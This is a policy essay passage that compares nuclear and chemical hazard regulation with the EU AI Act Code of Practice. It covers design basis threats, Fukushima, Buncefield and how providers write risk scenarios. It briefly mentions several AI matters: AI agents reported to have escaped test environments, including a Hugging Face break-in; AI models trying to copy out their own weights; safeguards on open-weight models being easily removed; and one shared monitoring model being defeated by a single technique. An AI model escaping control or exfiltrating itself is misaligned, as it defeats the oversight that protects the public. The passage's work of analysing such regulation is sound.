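An accident does not seek out the weakest part of a plant, but an attacker can. Suppose a site has five possible routes of attack. Four are on the list, and strong defences give an attacker a 5% chance of success on each. Nobody has listed the fifth, where the chance is 80%. The table shows the attacker's overall chance of success, using these invented figures:

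| | Listed routes at 5% | Listed routes at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker chooses a route at random | 20% | 16.8% |
| Attacker knows about the unlisted route | 80% | 80% |

Further work on the listed routes gives no added protection against an attacker who knows of an unlisted one. An unlisted scenario can therefore matter more in security than in accident analysis, where its contribution to risk depends on how often it happens by chance. Strong defences may still persuade the attacker to choose another site, but that only moves the danger.

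The example also shows why the NRC keeps details secret. If the attacker cannot tell which route is undefended, the attack's chance of success falls from 80% to 20%. But under the design basis threat, attackers may have an informed accomplice on the staff, so a site that relied on secrecy would be weak against an attacker it must be able to stop.

Past attacks are also a less reliable guide than past equipment failures, because attackers respond to defences. In 2003 NRC staff recommended against including infiltration by air in the design basis threat, partly because terrorists had rarely used it against fixed sites. Terrorists might have had less reason to try it while easier methods worked. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, al Qaeda considered a nuclear plant near New York as a target for the 2001 attacks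 but rejected it partly because its operatives wrongly believed the airspace was protected.

The NRC reviews the threat twice a year, so it can respond to new methods of attack. But in 2003 the commissioners wanted a period without major changes so that plants could adjust, and attackers have no reason to wait for such a period to end.

A company could not write this list well on its own, because it lacks access to the government's intelligence. This argument for a prescribed list is stronger than any that applies to pipe breaks, since a reactor's designer usually knows more about its pipes than the regulator does. Still, the NRC's advantage is limited, because it depends on other agencies for intelligence, and GAO found that very little of that intelligence concerned nuclear plants specifically. NRC staff had to infer the likely size of an attack from the size of terrorist cells around the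 world.

Secrecy makes mistakes in those judgements harder to find. Residents cannot check whether the assumed attack is realistic, and the judges in 2009 had to decide without seeing the NRC's aircraft studies. GAO's investigation offers a partial solution. Its staff examined the secret drafts and votes, then wrote a classified report and a public one. An outside auditor with similar access could review secret scenarios for AI models, some of which already undergo classified testing.

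### Frontier AI and the attacker's knowledge

AI could make it easier to find gaps that a regulator is trying to hide. In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, brought nuclear security experts and AI developers together in workshops that the Forum funded. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports that participants expected AI to help attackers most in choosing targets and planning attacks. A model could combine licensing documents, environmental reports and satellite images to infer a site's layout, suggest what redacted passages contain, or look for failures that the operator's safety analysis missed.

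This is expert judgement rather than an experimental result. Some participants doubted how much the newest models add, since older software can also sort through large amounts of data. Attacking the most dangerous sites would probably still require physical access. But the concern applies to any published safety case, including one for an AI model, because a detailed explanation of what the developer considered also helps a reader work out what it did not.

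Case Lackner and Kara want AI developers to stop their models from reconstructing sensitive information about nuclear sites, and nuclear regulators and operators to prepare for attackers who use AI. They assign more of the work to regulators and operators because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily disable its safeguards. They also warn that a "static, checklist approach" to nuclear security cannot keep up with changing models. Their recommendations are about defending nuclear sites, and they do not propose a design basis threat for AI developers.

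A design basis threat could be useful for protecting a model's weights from theft. A government could specify the thieves' skills, budget and inside help, and testers could then try to steal the weights within those limits. The government would also have to decide whether a private company must withstand a foreign intelligence service. If it adopted the nuclear rule and excused companies from attacks they could not reasonably resist, it would have to defend the weights itself or accept that a capable state could steal them.

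## Fukushima and Buncefield: accidents outside the listed scenarios

On 11 December 2005 a petrol depot at Buncefield, north of London, exploded more violently than anyone in the British fuel industry had planned for. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted. The wave was far higher than engineers had allowed for. Regulators had reviewed the hazards at both sites. Fukushima's operator had calculated a wave of roughly the right height three years earlier but set the result aside, whereas most British experts did not know that an explosion like Buncefield's could happen.

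### The tsunami estimates

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained its permits for Fukushima Daiichi, Japan had no guideline for choosing a design tsunami. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*, the designers used the highest wave on record, which an earthquake in Chile had caused in 1960. It measured 3.1 metres at Onahama, a port about 40 kilometres south of the site.

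In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. The method relied on historical records, which showed no tsunami-generating earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, so it assumed none would occur there. In the same year a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the trench, including this part. TEPCO kept the engineers' method for its official estimates and used the research body's view in trial calculations.

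| Year | Height above the local reference level (metres) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 | Highest recorded wave at Onahama |
| 2002 | 5.7 | Civil engineers' method |
| 2008 | More than 9 | Trial calculation from a model of a tsunami in the year 869 |
| 2008 | 15.7 | Trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima |
| 2009 | 6.1 | Civil engineers' method with newer data on the seabed and tides |
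| 2011 | 11.5 to 15.5 | Actual flood around Units 1 to 4 |

*Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Omoto, 2016) gives the figure of 15.7 metres; the official inquiries give it as more than 15 metres. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the reference level. A 6.1-metre wave would not have reached them, but a 15.7-metre wave would have flooded the ground around them to a depth of more than 5 metres.

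The 2011 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency generators started as they should. Less than an hour later the tsunami flooded the generators, the electrical switchgear and the pumps that supplied seawater for cooling. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost all power, and Unit 3 had only batteries. The fuel in Unit 1 was damaged within four to five hours. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

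TEPCO points out that the earthquake matched neither of its trial scenarios. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake released about 11 times as much energy as the magnitude 8.3 earthquake assumed for the highest estimate. But defences built for that estimate, 15.7 metres, would have kept out most of the water. An operator can therefore correctly estimate what a plant must survive even if it is wrong about the cause of the accident.

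### Why TEPCO and its regulator kept the lower figure

TEPCO considered the 15.7-metre estimate hypothetical because its engineers had calculated it by moving a model of an earthquake source about 200 kilometres to the north to the sea off Fukushima. In June 2009, about a year after the calculation, the company asked the civil engineers' society to develop a suitable model. The society was still working on it when the tsunami came. Meanwhile, TEPCO raised some pump motors to match its 6.1-metre estimate but did nothing to keep water away from the emergency generators.

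The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), also knew about the problem. According to the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the cabinet-appointed Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, TEPCO gave NISA results from its trial calculations in August and September 2009 and again in March 2011, days before the accident. NISA did not ask for any protective measures. The committee thought TEPCO should have acted despite its doubts, because records cover few tsunamis and a tsunami far above the design height could disable many safety systems at once.

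A separate commission appointed by the National Diet, Japan's parliament, was harsher. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) says that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all power. NISA still told operators that they need not consider a station blackout, then asked them to write the justification for this. The commission concluded that TEPCO resisted new requirements because they might interrupt its reactors' operation or weaken its position in lawsuits. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it had accepted the civil engineers' method without checking whether the method was valid. The Investigation Committee considered it another obstacle that improving the plant's safety could look like admitting the plant had been unsafe.

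Low probabilities gave TEPCO a further reason to wait. Omoto reports that a 2006 study put a 10-metre tsunami at about 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 100,000 years. That would have been too rare for the design basis even under the established British level for natural hazards, 10⁻⁴ a year. But the correction by Ord and colleagues for a possible flaw in the argument applies here too. Suppose a reviewer had thought there was a 10% chance that the study's model was wrong and that such a wave really came once in 1,000 years:

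0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

This modest doubt makes the estimate 11 times higher, enough to bring the wave into the design basis. The parliamentary commission went further and accused TEPCO of relying on a biased calculation.

The commission thought the tsunami was foreseeable and called the accident "manmade". A Tokyo court nevertheless acquitted three former TEPCO executives of negligence in 2019, and the Supreme Court let the acquittals of the two surviving defendants stand in 2025. But a regulator needs much less proof to require watertight doors than a court needs to convict someone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets international nuclear safety standards, notes in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible. Earthquakes of that size had, however, struck similar parts of the Pacific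 coast in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964.

Formally approving the scenario list would probably not have helped, since NISA had already accepted the method that produced the low estimates. It might even have given TEPCO another argument for waiting. An outside reviewer with access to the 2008 calculation would have had a better chance of changing the outcome, but NISA did not publish or keep records of its evaluations of TEPCO's tsunami defences.

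### The explosion at Buncefield

Buncefield was subject to the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which cover British sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. The operator of a high-hazard site must write a safety report showing that it has identified its major accident hazards and taken the measures necessary to prevent accidents and limit the harm. HSE and an environmental regulator examine the report and give the operator their conclusions, which a new site must wait for before it starts operating. They must prohibit operation if the measures are seriously deficient, but they do not license the site.

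The industry and HSE treated a large fire in a pool of spilled fuel as the worst credible accident at a petrol depot. They knew that petrol vapour could ignite, but expected a cloud in the open to burn without producing much pressure. Planning advice for the land around depots also assumed a pool fire, so buildings could be built where a fire would not reach them but an explosion might.

During the night of 10 to 11 December, petrol was flowing by pipeline into Tank 912. The gauge stuck, so the control room saw a constant level while the tank continued to fill. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the petrol got too high, but it did not work. Petrol overflowed for more than 20 minutes and formed a dense, low cloud of vapour that spread beyond the site before igniting, as HSE's *Buncefield investigation* describes. The explosion and fires injured 43 people, according to the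 law firm CMS's summary, *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring offices were nearly empty.

Investigators estimated a pressure of 700 to 1,000 millibars in the car parks next to the depot, where the usual methods would have predicted 20 to 50. HSE's *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1* says that no major hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated an explosion this severe. Later research suggested that trees and undergrowth along the site's edge had accelerated the flame.

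The British authorities set up the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, chaired by Lord Newton. In its *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report*, Newton admitted that the board had at first accepted the common expert view that the explosion was unprecedented. It soon learned that large clouds of petrol vapour had ignited elsewhere. In 1983, for example, an overfilled petrol tank had caused a fatal explosion at Newark, New Jersey.

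The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board published its *Buncefield initial report* in July 2006, when the violence of the explosion was still unexplained. The board nevertheless held that operators and planners could no longer dismiss such an explosion as not credible, and its later recommendations covered both the design of depots and development around them. This is a sensible way to handle an unexplained accident, because something that has happened is credible whether or not anyone can model it.

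A scenario prescribed by the regulator would not necessarily have covered the Buncefield explosion. EPA's worst case for flammable substances is a vapour cloud explosion, but its program exempts petrol stored for use as motor fuel. EPA's worst case for toxic gas assumes a light wind, but even that may be too strong for an explosion like Buncefield's. HSE's *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents* found that a high proportion of large vapour cloud explosions occur in little or no wind.

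Overfilling, the first step in the accident, was a known risk. The gauge and the switch were there to guard against it, and the gauge had stuck repeatedly in the months before. If the operator had kept both devices working, it would have prevented the explosion, even without knowing that one was possible. A list that includes the start of an accident can therefore protect against consequences that nobody has predicted, provided the operator maintains the safeguards.

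### Defence in depth

The IAEA divides defence in depth into five levels. The operator first tries to prevent faults through sound design and maintenance, and then to detect and correct faults before they become accidents. Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, deal with the accidents in the design basis. If these systems fail, the staff try to limit damage to the core and keep radioactive material inside the containment building. The last level is the emergency response outside the plant, including evacuation.

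These levels can cope with an unlisted cause if at least one still works. But at Fukushima a single flood caused the first three to fail and deprived staff of the power, instruments and controls they needed for the fourth.

Suppose three safety systems each fail in one accident in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one accident in a million (0.01³). Now suppose that all three are in the same basement, and that one accident in 1,000 begins with a flood that disables them. The combined failure rate is then about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher, although each system is nearly as reliable as before. A fourth system in that basement would make almost no difference.

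Different equipment in a different place would have helped. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived the tsunami, and the staff used it to cool both Unit 5 and Unit 6, which had been shut down before the earthquake. TEPCO also had an early warning that its safeguards shared a weakness. In 1991 a corroded pipe leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour into a room containing Unit 1's emergency power equipment. An engineer could have found the weakness by asking what else could flood that room, without predicting a tsunami.

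Defence in depth therefore depends on a thorough search for weaknesses that its levels share. If an AI developer used one model to screen requests, monitor users and review alerts, a technique that fooled the model might defeat all three safeguards.

### Safety margins and sudden failures

A safety margin is the difference between what a plant is designed to survive and what it can actually survive. It protects against listed events that turn out worse than expected. At Fukushima, the shaking was considerably stronger than the designers had estimated, yet the IAEA found no sign that it had caused notable damage to safety equipment. However, the National Diet of Japan's commission thought the earthquake might have caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1.

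The plant had no comparable margin against flooding. A wave just below 10 metres would have damaged the seawater pumps on lower ground near the shore, but a slightly higher one could also have flooded the generators and switchgear. Engineers call such a sudden loss of safety a cliff edge, and British operators must check for one just beyond the design basis.

An ordinary safety margin would not have been enough. Adding 50% to TEPCO's official estimate of 6.1 metres gives about 9.2 metres, still below the 10-metre level of the main buildings. Matching the highest flood around them would have required adding about 150%. A check for cliff edges, which determines the height at which the plant fails and what happens then, would have been more useful. It would have revealed the 10-metre threshold without anyone first having to decide which earthquake was credible.

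Both methods need a quantity that can increase, such as water depth, temperature or pressure, so they don't help with an unlisted danger of a different kind. At Buncefield, a larger allowance for heat from a pool fire would not necessarily have protected a building from blast. The AI safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues also includes a margin, a year of expected improvement. This margin allows for a model getting better at tasks the developer already tests, but not for a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test.

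### Design extension conditions

Since 2012, IAEA standards have called for designers to consider some accidents beyond the design basis, called design extension conditions. These include simultaneous failures of several safety systems and accidents in which the core melts. As under the NRC's station blackout rules, designers may use realistic assumptions, but they must still keep any release of radioactive material within acceptable limits. They choose the conditions using engineering judgement, fixed-rule analysis and probabilistic risk assessment. When designers start from a melted core, equipment for containing the damage can help whatever caused it. The severe accident analysis that operators of Britain's most hazardous nuclear sites carry out has the same advantage.

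But design extension conditions are another list, and the designer can leave something off it. An analysis might make the same assumptions as TEPCO's accident planning, which expected that if one reactor lost all AC power, its neighbours could still help, staff would soon restore the power, and batteries would keep working throughout. According to the IAEA, these assumptions were in line with typical international practice at the time, so a foreign reviewer might have accepted them too.

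### Portable equipment

After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps, generators and other equipment, and in 2019 it made the requirement permanent in 10 CFR 50.155. Operators must plan for an extreme natural event that cuts off all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water. They must keep every reactor on the site and its stored fuel cool, and protect each containment. The industry also keeps spare equipment at two national centres, in Tennessee and Arizona, to send to a plant in trouble.

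These plans start from the loss of power and cooling, so the operator does not have to predict which natural event will cause it. The same rule requires plans for fires or explosions that destroy large parts of a plant, a requirement that came from security orders the NRC issued after the attacks of September 2001. Japan's parliamentary commission thought the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed those American measures on and TEPCO had adopted them, because equipment bought to prepare for terrorist attacks could also have helped against a tsunami.

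Fukushima also shows how portable equipment can fail. Water had damaged so much of the switchgear that generator trucks had almost nowhere to connect. Staff at Unit 1 prepared a route for pumping in water, but the reactor pressure was too high for the pumps, and the staff had no power to open the valves that would reduce it. The first water went in about 12 hours after the tsunami, by which time the fuel was already badly damaged. Besides buying portable equipment, an operator therefore has to protect the connections, practise the work and finish it in time.

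Another gap in the American rule is that it requires operators to protect the equipment only against natural events as large as those in the plant's design basis. An operator that had underestimated the highest flood could store its backup pumps where that flood would reach them, and lose them along with the original equipment. Many operators have gone further than the rule requires.

### The European stress tests

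European governments asked for "stress tests" of their nuclear plants within weeks of the Fukushima accident. Operators examined their own plants under a common specification, national regulators reviewed the results, and teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports. The tests covered earthquakes, floods and extreme weather, loss of power and cooling, and management of severe accidents.

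Operators had to look beyond the design basis for earthquakes and floods and find the point at which the plant would lose essential safety functions. They also had to assume that successive lines of defence failed, however unlikely this was, and work out how long staff would have before the fuel was damaged. They found that staff at four reactors might have less than an hour to restore power or cooling. In October 2012 the European Commission concluded that no reactor needed to close on safety grounds, but that nearly all needed improvements. It estimated that these would cost between €10 billion and €25 billion in total.

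This method suits disputes like the one over TEPCO's trial calculations. An operator can't end the analysis by calling a tsunami improbable, because it has to report the wave height at which the plant would fail. The regulator can then ask what a watertight door would cost.

The specification still focused on particular hazards, mainly those the tsunami had made topical. Governments dealt with terrorist attacks separately. The tests also depended heavily on the operators' own analyses, and a plant can change after a test. The European Union later required countries to review one chosen safety topic together at least every six years. This covers more hazards over time but leaves long gaps between reviews of any one of them.

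### Duties to report new information and revise the case

Some of the knowledge that could have prevented both accidents already existed. Before the Buncefield explosion, COMAH required operators to review their safety reports at least every five years, and sooner if new facts or technical knowledge justified it. The Newark accident had happened 22 years earlier, but the review duty had no effect because British operators and regulators had not recognised the earlier explosions as relevant to their own depots. A duty to revise a safety report works only if someone looks for accidents elsewhere and asks whether they could happen at the operator's own site.

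Japan had required a safety review of each nuclear plant every ten years since 2003, but operators did not have to re-examine outside hazards such as tsunamis. NISA separately ordered operators to check their plants against earthquake guidelines issued in 2006. TEPCO was supposed to finish this check by June 2009, but decided internally to postpone the deadline to January 2016, according to the parliamentary commission. After the accident, Japan replaced NISA with a more independent regulator, which introduced stricter rules in 2013 and required plants to reassess earthquake and tsunami hazards.

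A duty to report can reduce such delays. In the United States, 10 CFR 50.9 requires a nuclear operator to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public safety. But the operator decides what is significant, and a company in TEPCO's position might have said that a hypothetical calculation did not qualify.

The rule would work better with a trigger the company cannot dispute, like EPA's requirement to revise a plan if a reported distance could double or halve. TEPCO's tsunami estimate of 15.7 metres was more than two and a half times its official 5.7 metres, and above the level of the main buildings. Either comparison could have triggered a report in 2008, before anyone had decided whether the scenario was credible.

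Reporting would still not have been enough, because NISA already had some of the estimates and did nothing. The IAEA recommends that operators reassess hazards periodically and promptly make any necessary corrections or take temporary protective measures. Temporary measures are important because a permanent solution can take years. At Fukushima, nearly three years passed between the 15.7-metre calculation and the tsunami. That was probably too little time to agree on a new design height and build a sea wall, but enough to seal some doors and move a generator uphill.

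## The EU Code of Practice: four specified risks and others found by the provider

Like EPA's rules for chemical plants, the European Union's rules for the most capable AI models specify some dangers and leave the company to identify others. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice must consider four named risks, search for others, and write threat scenarios for all of them. It reports its findings to the regulator but does not need approval to release the model.

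### Article 55 and the Code

The duties come from *Article 55* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A provider (the company that puts a model on the EU market) must test its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks". It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk.

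Article 55 does not say which systemic risks to assess. The Commission appointed independent experts to supply the details in a code of practice, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), contains ten commitments.

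Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Public authorities have therefore accepted the four named risks as a starting list for the whole industry, but they have not accepted what any particular company adds to it. Following the Code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance.

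### The four specified risks

A signatory must assess these risks for every model the chapter covers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, makes an attack much worse, or contributes to an accident.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
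- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

A provider cannot leave out one of these risks on the grounds that it is improbable, but it can conclude after analysis that the risk is acceptable.

The four specified risks are categories that do not identify an attacker, a method or a target. The NRC requires reactor designers to analyse a particular accident, the rupture of the largest coolant pipe. The Code requires signatories to consider cyber offence but does not say which attacks to analyse, so two companies can cover the same four risks with entirely different scenarios.

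### The search for further risks

Under Measure 2.1, the provider must also list other risks that its model might pose. It starts from the five areas in the Act's definition: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power.

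The provider must consider past incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. It must also consider relevant information from the Act's scientific panel and from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the AI Office published a warning about a new danger, every signatory would therefore have to consider it, even without an amendment to the Code. But a provider could still decide to leave that danger off its list.

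Next, the provider examines where each risk could come from. The Code names possible sources, such as an ability to plan over long periods, a tendency to collude with other models, or access to critical infrastructure. The provider then decides which risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on the model.

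The first of these conditions can exclude serious dangers. If an employer used a model to screen job applications and the model discriminated against women, the provider could argue that much weaker models do the same. Even if the harm were widespread, it might not count as systemic and so would be left off this list, though other parts of EU law may cover it.

### From a risk to its scenarios

Measure 2.2 requires the provider to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, but lets the provider decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. EPA, by contrast, tells a chemical plant how many scenarios to submit.

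For harmful manipulation, a provider preparing to release a new chatbot might include a scenario in which a political consultancy contacts 200,000 undecided voters before an election and uses the model to hold private conversations with them.

The provider first gathers information that does not depend on its model, such as studies of persuasion and records of past campaigns. It then runs a trial to see whether the model can change volunteers' voting intentions. The testers must prompt and adapt the model at least as well as the people in the scenario could, so a provider that imagined only amateurs could test less thoroughly than one that imagined professionals.

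Measure 3.3 requires the provider to model how the harm would happen, building on the scenarios. In this example, the consultancy opens accounts, contacts voters, gets some to reply and changes some of their minds. If 30% reply and the model changes the votes of 4% of those, the campaign shifts

200,000 × 0.30 × 0.04 = 2,400 votes

The provider must also estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and may give the result as a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number. The estimate depends heavily on the scenario. If the provider had assumed that the consultancy could reach only 20,000 people before someone noticed, the same trial result would give 240 votes. Either assumption could be reasonable, but the provider chooses between them, and the smaller figure makes the model easier to release.

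The Code is more specific about theft of a model. A provider must defend its unreleased models against, among others, an outside group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. The group has several months, up to €1 million and major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no initial access to the company. The provider must also prepare for insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out. This list of attackers is close to a design basis threat, except that the figures are public and the provider must add any other attackers it expects.

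### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The provider sets its own limits. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

Suppose a provider sets its next tier for manipulation at changing the minds of 6% of trial participants, and its model has changed the minds of 4%. The provider must add a safety margin for later improvements, weak testing and safeguards that might fail, but the Code does not specify how large the margin should be. Adding a quarter brings the figure to 5%, which is below the tier, while adding a half brings it to 6%, which reaches the tier.

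If that tier is unacceptable under the provider's rules without further safeguards, the provider must act before going ahead. It might block accounts that contact voters in bulk, restrict access to the model, or not release it. The provider then repeats the assessment, starting with the search for risks.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A provider can skip this if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching, or if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one. The second exception applies only if the provider foresees no materially different scenario for the new model, among other conditions. A provider that misses a new scenario could therefore also skip the outside test that might have revealed it. The other conditions reduce this danger, since the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase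 the risk.

Finally, the provider must determine that each risk it has identified, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. The Code does not require a separate completeness claim, but any conclusion about the overall risk depends on one. Testing must also include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour, which is a useful check because it lets testers look beyond the scenarios already written.

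### What the AI Office receives

The provider sends the AI Office several documents, most of which say little about individual scenarios:

| Document | Deadline | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Notification under the Act | Within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of the provider learning that it will | Evidence that the model is in the regulated class |
| Safety and security framework | Within five business days of the company's own approval, which must come at least two weeks before release | Procedures, risk tiers and planned safeguards |
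| Model report | By the time of release | The search for risks, modelling, test results, risk estimates and reasons for proceeding |
| Updated model report | Within five business days of the company's own approval | New findings and an explanation of the changes |

The AI Office would therefore normally see a provider's first framework at least a week before release, but may not see the model report until release day. If it considers the provider to be acting in good faith, it can also let the provider submit the full report up to 15 business days late. The provider must then send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding, but that report need not describe how it searched for risks or modelled them. The AI Office might therefore not learn which dangers the provider considered until three weeks after the public gained access.

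Even the full report need not list the scenarios. The provider must describe the results of its modelling, which usually reveal the main scenarios, and explain how it searched for further risks. But an official who wanted to know which scenarios the provider had considered and rejected might have to ask for them.

The AI Office does not approve any of these documents in advance. Providers can release a model without waiting for the Office to reply, and its silence does not count as acceptance. The Code therefore has nothing like ONR's hold points. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, still thinks the chapter could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it.

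### Harm from an unlisted scenario

A signatory must report serious incidents whether or not it foresaw the harm. The deadline for an initial report runs from when the signatory learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to property.

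The provider must also update its model report if an incident, a near miss or a new capability seriously weakens the case for accepting the risk. It must normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. Each update requires a fresh assessment, including a search for risks. These deadlines would make it harder to delay as TEPCO did. However, the provider decides when new evidence has seriously weakened its case, and the Code requires an update only within a "reasonable" time.

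### How the drafts changed the list

The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The first had six compulsory risk categories, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The experts later dropped automated research as a separate category, and the final text lists AI that creates or improves other AI without human involvement as a possible cause of loss of control.

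Discrimination caused a larger dispute. The third draft moved it to a second list of risks, which providers only had to consider including. METR, an AI testing organisation, based its example *Safety and Security Framework* mainly on that draft, and the example has the same four main risks as the final Code.

Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act argued in a March 2025 letter to the Commission that the Act protects fundamental rights and democracy, and that a code could not make assessing risks to them optional. Civil rights groups, including the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, made similar criticisms. Technology companies, by contrast, complained that parts of the drafts, especially compulsory outside testing, went beyond the Act.

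The final Code kept the shorter list but required providers to search for other risks. When providers compile their lists, they must consider discrimination and risks to democratic processes as examples, but they can still conclude that neither is a systemic risk. This requirement is weaker than the one critics wanted, which would have made providers assess both.

There is a reasonable case for the shorter list, since weaker models can also discriminate and the problem is not clearly specific to the most advanced ones. But the same argument applies to some forms of manipulation, which stayed on the compulsory list. The drafters made a political and practical choice as well as a technical one, and a regulator that approved scenario lists would have to make many more like it.

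### Who signed

By September 2026, the Commission had listed 21 organisations as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. Meta had publicly refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

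A company that does not sign the Code is not bound by its four risk categories, but it must still comply with Article 55. It has to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate, which would be difficult if the method left out biological weapons or cyberattacks. The four risks may therefore influence even companies that rejected the Code.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

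Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act does not make a provider wait for the result. The AI Office may evaluate a model when a provider's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. If it found that a provider had overlooked a serious scenario, it could challenge the provider's list of scenarios by arguing that the provider had failed to assess the risk properly, though this would usually happen after release.

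The Commission first used these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to 虎嗅网's commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), that is the day Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests.

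One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen said they included developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Mondaq, a second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Some news reports instead give the figure of 30 for the safety requests.

The requests followed several incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their advanced models under control. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself, according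 to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

In October the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies, and the requests did not establish that anyone had broken the law (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Virkkunen said that the Commission draws on the scientific panel's 60 experts and advises companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to allow for this. Such advice could influence a provider's scenarios before release but would bind neither the provider nor the Commission.

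### Models in training or internal use

A model can cause harm before its developer releases it, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Whether the Act covers unreleased models is disputed.

The argument that the Act does not cover models before their release rests on its definitions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Another article of the Act excludes such work from its scope. Huijts, a competition lawyer, concludes that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the rules. 虎嗅网 makes the same argument and adds that the Act defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market.

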